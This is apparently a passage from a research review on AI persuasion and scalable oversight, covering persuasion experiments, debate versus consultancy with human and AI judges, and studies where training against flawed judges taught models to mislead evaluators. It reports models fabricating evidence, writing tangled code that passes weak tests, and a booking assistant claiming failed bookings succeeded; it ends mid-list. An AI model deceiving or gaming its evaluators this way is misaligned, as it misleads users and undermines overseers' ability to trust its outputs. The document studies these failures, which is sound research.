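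GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the chats, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (correlation 0.84). All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings of other models' messages are reliable.

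These experiments show whether a persuader's supporting claims stay accurate as it becomes more persuasive. They cannot measure a truth advantage, because a political stance has no correct answer.

### Choosing the reply that persuades most

One way to increase persuasiveness was a reward model that predicted how people would react.

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o and recorded how much each person's opinion changed.
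2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation up to any point.
3. In new conversations, the persuader drafted 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This optimizes against a judge through selection, without changing the persuader's parameters. The judge is a model of human reactions, and its score doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

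Using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family by 2.32 points, from 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, or about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o thought to be far larger. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

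Other ways of improving a model did not reduce accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and left their persuasiveness almost unchanged. Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. So the trade-off depends on how the developer makes the model more persuasive.

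### Asking for facts

Presenting many facts and much evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models considerably less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims under the other instructions |
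|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also made far more claims when told to use facts, more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. People therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

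OpenAI's own updates had a similar effect. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers believe the two versions are about the same size, so they attribute the difference to the later training.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information about the listener. Such a persuader would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

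### Cause or by-product?

These persuaders may have done better because they used falsehoods. An invented statistic can fit an argument better than any real one. Alternatively, they may have done better by making more claims, and then run short of accurate ones.

The researchers tested the first explanation by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the instruction added only about one inaccurate claim in every 40, so it shows almost nothing about how persuasive widespread fabrication would be.

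Across all the conditions, persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion in any of the three experiments.

These figures are associations, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or how seriously people take it. The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's 2.32-point gain. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points. It probably also picked better claims or wording.

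So on political questions, inaccurate claims seem to be more a by-product of persuasiveness than a cause of it. This may not hold when the conclusion itself is false. In the conspiracy experiments, telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its success at promoting the theories by more than half. Most policy disputes have real evidence on both sides, but little honest evidence supports a false theory, so made-up claims probably help more there.

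An experiment with AI models as both persuader and audience fits this explanation. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how far a second model, the juror, moved towards conviction. When the juror started out doubtful, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with the juror's change of mind. The prosecutor models also became worse at recognising fabricated claims as false, so some of the fabrications were probably errors rather than lies. A model juror may be easier to fool with invented evidence than a person would be.

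The falsehoods are just as much of a problem for a judge if they are a by-product. If true and false claims earn the same credit, a generator has no incentive to check its claims. Suppose it can recall ten solid facts on a topic and would have to research any others. An eleventh claim that merely sounds right earns as much credit as a researched one and takes almost no effort.

### Which stage of training adds persuasiveness

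Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that a different kind of training worked best. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, because it still refused to write persuasive text, and then on persuasive arguments. In the last stage they used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded people more.

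The 835 participants, all in the US, read short texts on ten political issues. The average change of opinion on the study's scale was 0.103 after the conspiracy stage, 0.178 after the persuasive arguments and 0.185 after preference optimization. The gain from the second stage was significant, but the further gain from the third was not.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse. Imitating persuasive conversations added nothing, but selecting replies by a reward model's score helped. Both results could be right because the studies differ. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from the same arguments they had used in the previous stage, so their model had little new to learn in the last stage. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on more than 56,000 conversations.

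There are also reasons to doubt the newer result. GPT-4, writing texts tailored to each reader, did no better than a single neutral sentence (0.055 against 0.056), whereas in the 2025 experiments one 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. In a supplementary regression, GPT-4 led the neutral sentence by 0.127 among people with a median starting opinion, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The researchers did not preregister the study. They also did not measure the accuracy of the texts, so the study provides no evidence on whether more persuasive texts are less accurate.

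### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If the number of claims matters so much, AI systems should have an advantage over people, who cannot type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Participants chatted by text with either a person or a frontier model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and were not told which. In the three experiments on political opinions, the models were instructed to use facts and evidence.

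| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

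Then 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the table comes from a comparison within that second experiment. Measured the same way, the AI had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.

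The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it respond more slowly and write less. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words. The limited version waited about 92 seconds and averaged 55 words, like the debaters, and its lead over the coached group fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

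Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. But the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Coached debaters tied with an AI that made about 12 claims per conversation, although the reported gains imply that the debaters made only four or five. Their claims may have been better chosen. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

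The AI also raised more in donations than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading doesn't help a judge who has to give a verdict immediately.

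The results apply to text conversations between strangers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human replies, but this also stopped the debaters from using passages they had prepared. Experts who could paste from their notes might have done better.

### A judge who cannot check claims as fast as they arrive

The AI made its 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, roughly one every 23 seconds. If a judge needed two minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take 74 minutes.

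The participants did not sense which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's impression that it had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. By the definition used here, persuading people through volume of claims is sophistry, because it works about equally well whether or not the claims are true.

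A large amount of evidence can still reasonably change someone's mind. If 80% of claims are accurate, 37 claims from an impartial source should count for more than five claims from that source. But a persuader picks claims that suit its side, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, so its claims deserve less weight.

A judge with little time can check a sample of the claims, but the effect of checking depends on how the judge treats a false one. Suppose 7 of the 37 claims are false and the judge checks five at random. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five is false. If the judge discards the false claims found and believes the rest, the persuader loses one or two claims and still has more than 30. If the judge rejects the whole case after finding one false claim, the persuader loses the case two times in three, and adding careless claims becomes a bad strategy. Irving and colleagues'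 rule against debaters caught in a lie is equally strict.

Strict checks also fail some honest persuaders, because they make mistakes too. A persuader whose claims are 95% accurate would fail the same five-claim check about 23% of the time.

A simpler remedy is to limit the length of the persuader's messages and how quickly they arrive. Together, these limits reduced the AI's effect by about 4.2 points in the debater experiment. But they also restrict an honest persuader, who may need more facts than the limits allow, as in the earlier example of the claim with 20 features.

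## Experiments in which an opponent answers the persuader

In the experiments on persuasion, judges had to find the persuader's mistakes alone, but in a debate, an opponent who knows as much as the persuader looks for them too. To measure how much this helps, researchers test the same kind of question in both debate and consultancy, where the persuader has no opponent, and compare how often judges reach the right answer.

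### How the comparison works

Each question has one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, the two debaters defend different answers. In consultancy, a single persuader, the consultant, defends an answer that the researchers pick at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In the early experiments, a consultant could write as much as two debaters combined, so that judges in both protocols read about the same amount of argument.

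Most of the early experiments also let only the persuaders see the text under discussion. They used hard questions from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long texts. Most people got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text, and everyone got them right with unlimited time. The texts were old science fiction stories, so a judge was unlikely to know the answers already. Hiding the story gives the persuader much more knowledge than the judge, even when the persuader is no more intelligent.

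The judge gets some firm evidence, because the persuaders can quote the story and software marks quotations that match it word for word. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, each speech could include up to 250 characters of quotation, so a round of debate revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges reported how likely they thought each answer was. They lost one point for putting only 50% on the right answer and 0.05 points for every extra round, so they had reason to stop once further argument seemed unlikely to help.

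The researchers, a team at New York University, also hid how long each debater took to write. The dishonest debater often took longer, so judges saw a pair of speeches only after both were finished. The delay fits the psychological evidence that lying takes people more effort. But a judge can easily lose this clue, as judges did here when the researchers removed it to make the test fair.

### The early results

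Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that the first attempts, debates of one or two turns, did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Longer exchanges with verified quotations did better. A New York University team used people as debaters, most of them from the university's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

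| Experiment | Judges | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the New York University team replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. Their analysis of the human sessions supported this explanation. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater would have used. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant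 would do more often.

Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by making the persuaders more convincing. The model wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. They rated 20 debaters by how often they won, much as chess players are rated. Every debater did better when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters, so judges made fewer mistakes as debaters got stronger. The same selection made consultants more convincing, but dishonest consultants gained more than honest ones, so judges made more mistakes.

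This is the best early evidence that an opponent changes what optimization against a judge produces. But the optimization was mild, because it only chose among a few drafts from 2023 models.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Carro and colleagues report that debate had only a small benefit in this setting over letting the judge answer directly. Accuracy sometimes fell, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Much of the gain in the story experiments may therefore come from the information the debaters pass on.

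### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who has not read the story starts with almost no opinion, but judges with strong opinions may be harder to help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied such judges using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Each said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. GPT-4o had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

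Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference came mainly from people with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. Sceptics improved under both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them could be due to chance. All 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals.

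Judges' stated confidence was less accurate after consultancy, where they heard only one side, than after debate. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate (lower is better). Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on models arguing against their own beliefs, wrote pairs of true and false statements instead of hiding a text. The statements covered ten subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 participants saw only one debate or consultancy, and the researchers balanced those who began with a correct belief about the general subject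 against those who began with a mistaken one.

In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80. The rise under debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more errors to correct. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could also easily be chance in groups this small.

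Both studies record how many judges changed their answers, which shows where the benefit comes from.

| Judges | Protocol | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues, everyone | Debate | 11% | 35% |
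| Carro and colleagues, everyone | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

The opponent stopped the persuader from talking judges out of correct answers, but debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did. This protection is useful only when the judge starts with the right answer.

An opponent also makes it harder to correct a judge who is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, when a consultant argued for the truth to mainstream judges who had the wrong answer, 31 of 40 (78%) switched to the correct one. In debates, where an opponent defended the wrong answer, 43% did.

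### Is consultancy too weak a baseline?

Consultancy looks bad partly because the researchers make the consultant argue for falsehoods half the time. A model that chooses its own answers may be right far more often. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges this and presents consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, with the consultant deliberately assigned the dishonesty that such training might produce by accident. If a model mostly gives correct answers, its opponent will mostly be defending errors.

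The COVID-19 study has enough detail to estimate how much this matters. Judges ended up on the consultant's side in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of sessions, compared with 70% for debate. The two protocols would tie if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. So the objection is sound for everyday advice from a reliable model, where adding an opponent could make people less accurate.

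For developers who train on verdicts, the relevant measure is the factor in the odds formula from the counting argument. Approval after consultancy multiplied the odds that an answer is right by about 1.3 (84/63), compared with about 1.6 for the judges' own first choice and about 2.3 (70.1/29.9) for a verdict after debate. These factors do not depend on how often the generator is right, so the objection largely does not affect the comparison. The rates behind them could still change if judges knew that an adviser was usually reliable, since they would probably follow it more often, including when it was wrong.

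A factor of 2.3 is still small. If a generator were right on one hard problem in ten, about 20% of the answers that won a debate would be right, compared with 13% of those accepted after consultancy.

The other half of the objection is that nobody tells an ordinary generator to lie. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment without an opponent that suggests this makes less difference than one might expect. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and got 96 wrong. Fourteen AI models that could see the images then judged each answer, with or without an explanation.

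| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The model's ordinary reasoning misled judges as much as arguments built from 41 persuasion techniques. Judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, while their ability to tell them apart did not clearly change. Because their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the damage. Generic filler text did not have this effect, and an explanation taken from another question made judges much more likely to reject an answer, so the judges did respond to the content of the explanations.

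These judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Unlike the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become worse at rejecting wrong answers in the main test. Cai and colleagues did not add an opponent, so their results don't show whether one would have undone the effect.

### AI models as judges

A developer who trained with debate would probably leave most verdicts to an AI judge, but the evidence for AI judges is less consistent than the evidence for people. In the COVID-19 study, human judges were 70.1% accurate. AI judges were 69.8% accurate with ordinary instructions and 78.5% accurate when the researchers gave each model a person's background and beliefs to imitate.

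Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same Claude Opus 4.5 debates that they had shown to people.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model from Google, answered most questions correctly before the debates. Afterward, its number of correct answers fell by about a third, to about the level of a coin toss, even though one debater always defended the correct answer.

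The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew the facts from their training data. That would explain why the stronger models gained little, but not why Gemma gave up answers it already had. Gemma may not have known the facts well enough to resist a confident argument from a much stronger model, though the experiment did not vary the gap between debater and judge.

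To imitate biased judges, the researchers also told some models to hold a correct or a mistaken belief about the general subject. After hearing both sides, Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched in its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was mistaken. Among people with mistaken beliefs, accuracy instead rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The comparison is rough, because the instructions asked the model both to keep to its assigned view and to revise it for good reasons, and it may have just followed the instruction to keep it.

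Combining judges' verdicts helped humans more than models. When human judges who had read the same debate were grouped in threes, their majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Panels of identical models gained almost nothing from voting, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three, as one would expect of judges who make the same mistakes. Asking three identical models to discuss a case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

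### From "debate helps" to "the truth has an advantage"

In one sense, these results show that the truth is easier to defend. If equally skilled debaters take both sides of every question and judges are right 88% of the time, the true side wins 88% of the debates and the false side wins 12%. That is a truth advantage of 76 percentage points for those judges on those questions.

Some of that advantage existed before anyone argued. People who had seen neither the story nor a debate were right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, a gap of 20 points. In the COVID-19 study, the gap between the true and false sides grew from 26 points before the debate to 40 after it.

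Another part comes from evidence that neither side can fake, because an opponent who has found a flaw has to be able to show it to the judge. In the story experiments, when a debater misrepresents the plot, the opponent can respond with a verified quotation. The debates about unfamiliar science had no such evidence. In one of them, a debater argues that the US ban on supersonic passenger flights constrained an existing market, and cites Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Its opponent replies that nobody had built an aircraft capable of reliable supersonic commercial flight. Either claim is easy to look up, but the researchers did not allow participants to do so. Across all such debates, 42% of judges still ended up favoring the false statement.

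An average can also hide questions on which the false side usually wins. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study by a different group from the one behind the quiz experiment, found such questions using four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the mystery had most often thought guilty.

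They then rewrote one side's arguments in 64 of the 68 debates, using one of four tactics: tying everything to the facts the judge had heard first, adding length, using legal or technical jargon, or relying on logical fallacies. The rewritten side was the true one in half of these 64 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right.

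The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant alone. Participants reported bias only slightly more often in manipulated debates (55%) than in untouched ones (49%). The 30% who correctly named the side using the tactics sided with it less often, but they were no better at finding the culprit, because distrusting that side misled them when it was telling the truth.

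The 8.6 points come from debates that had already swayed at least one AI model. Before showing a debate to people, the researchers gave it to six models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. They regenerated the rest. The result therefore overstates the effect of a typical rhetorical tactic. However, a developer who trains debaters against an AI judge would select arguments in much the same way, and in this experiment arguments that had swayed models also swayed people.

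The direction of the effect is also in some doubt. The side that spoke first won 71% of verdicts in the untouched debates, 67% when it used the tactics and 50% when its opponent did. The tactics seem to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people judged the untouched debates, so the 71% may be too high by chance.

It is more troubling for debate that these judges did no better than guessing even when nobody used a tactic, getting about half of the 72 cases right. The study therefore cannot show that rhetoric overcomes a truth advantage, because the truth had no advantage on these stories. Even participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

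Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, and they attribute the difference to speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally come from the stories. Among participants who explained their verdict, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two.

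One of the stories shows how a false case can win. A diamond necklace disappears at a party. The thief's pointed heels leave marks in a thick carpet, and only one guest is wearing such heels. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34. Those who relied on something else, often the colonel's opportunity to hide the necklace, were right 4 times out of 16. Both sets of facts were true, and the debaters disagreed only about which mattered.

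In the story with 29% accuracy, the debater accusing the innocent suspect won 71% of the verdicts. If debaters could choose whom to accuse and were rewarded for winning, both would learn to accuse the innocent suspect in that story, and the judge would never hear the case against the culprit.

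## Experiments that train a model against a judge working alone

The debaters in those experiments did not learn from the verdicts, so the experiments don't show whether training would favour the false case. The simplest way to find out is to train a generator on a judge's verdicts, with no opponent, then measure how often people accept its outputs and how often the outputs are correct. If acceptance rises and correctness doesn't, training has made the generator more convincing but not more reliable.

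### Training on a stand-in for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test on two tasks. The reading task used QuALITY, the same question set as the early debate experiments. The generator, a small Llama 2 model, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a second small model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

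The researchers built three automatic judges to stand in for people during training:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate research.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
- For programming, the judge accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This judge's verdicts matched people's (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other (0.63).

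People then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the full passage and three minutes per question. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Judge used in training | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Change in human approval |
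|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a different mix of questions.

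After training, the evaluators' false positive rate was 65.1%, so by the odds formula from the counting argument, their approval could multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1.5 (1/0.651), even if they accepted every correct answer. Before training, the limit was 2.4.

The evaluators weren't careless. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). In the three cases, 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

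Their comments help explain why. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, each argument stuck to one answer, and the evidence it invented was plausible. In one case the model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

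The programming model learned to write tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

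Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself instead of the stand-in judges. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people because of the judges' flaws, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

### What the generator and its judge could see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, but found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

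The code gave the generator only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough information to settle each question, and it judged that the text did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o could be wrong in some cases, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

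Both reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the generator's argument. Without any of the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. The trained generator gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

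They then made three changes for the general reward model:

1. They replaced the generator with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
2. They gave the full story to both the generator and the reward model.
3. They told the generator to reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions so that it took account of whether quotations matched the story.

Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% with training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed around 50%, or chance. Reward and accuracy now rose together.

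A further run kept the newer model and the new instructions but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests most of the improvement depended on the story. But reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must have stopped it. Chandna and colleagues did not test which.

That conclusion depends on the re-examination's definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while reward rises. The definition excludes a generator whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance, which is what Wen and colleagues were worried about. Only human evaluators could have shown whether this happened in the re-examination, and it had none.

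The re-examination also covers only one of the three cases. Chandna and colleagues had a limited computing budget, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though it had the same blind spot. For programming, they found that the code truncated 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so that result is better supported than the reading result.

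### The reply, and what remains

Chandna and colleagues published their criticism with a reply from the original researchers, Wen and colleagues, who say they made the judges flawed on purpose. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article for every answer they rate. Earlier debate experiments had also hidden the story from the judge. Wen and colleagues add that popular training software commonly cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They still call the result unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

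The comparison with the debate experiments is weak because judges there could rely on verified quotations and, in some conditions, on an opponent, while the reward model had neither. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper does not mention the missing information. Its appendix does list what the task-specific reward model received, without the story, but a reader could easily miss what that implies.

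The conditions of the experiment matter more than the dispute about what counts as unintended. The reading result is poor evidence about what happens when developers give their models the text they are asking about. It is better evidence that sophistry learned against one judge can work on another, because the generator trained against a judge that had never seen the story, and its arguments then misled people who had the whole story but only three minutes to consult it. The re-examination does not affect this finding.

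Higher accuracy also does not rule out more convincing falsehoods. Suppose people accept 80% of correct answers, and training raises the generator's accuracy from 50% to 72% but also raises the share of wrong answers people accept from 41% to 65%. An accepted answer would then be right 76% of the time, up from 66%. Users would be better off on average, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. Nobody has measured whether the repaired training had this effect.

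### Only persuasion left to improve

Together, the two studies explain why the original generator learned what it did. It could rarely work out the right answer, so switching between the two answers gained it nothing on average. The judge could not check the answer either, so it would not have rewarded the switch. Better-sounding arguments did earn more reward, and they were almost the only thing training could still improve.

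Once the generator and the judge both had the full story, the generator could also earn reward by finding the right answer. But because both received the story, the result doesn't show which of them needed it. Nobody tried giving the story only to the generator, which would resemble a capable system working for a judge who cannot follow its work. In Google DeepMind's study, reward rose and accuracy fell when a weaker model was the only judge.

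An experiment with a booking assistant comes closer to that missing case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll (who also co-wrote the re-examination) and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on simulated user ratings. In one set of conversations, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event. The assistant calls a booking tool, which always returns an error message that the assistant sees but the user doesn't.

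A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups and repeated the process with fresh conversations. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and within a few rounds it learned three ways to avoid admitting it:

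- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
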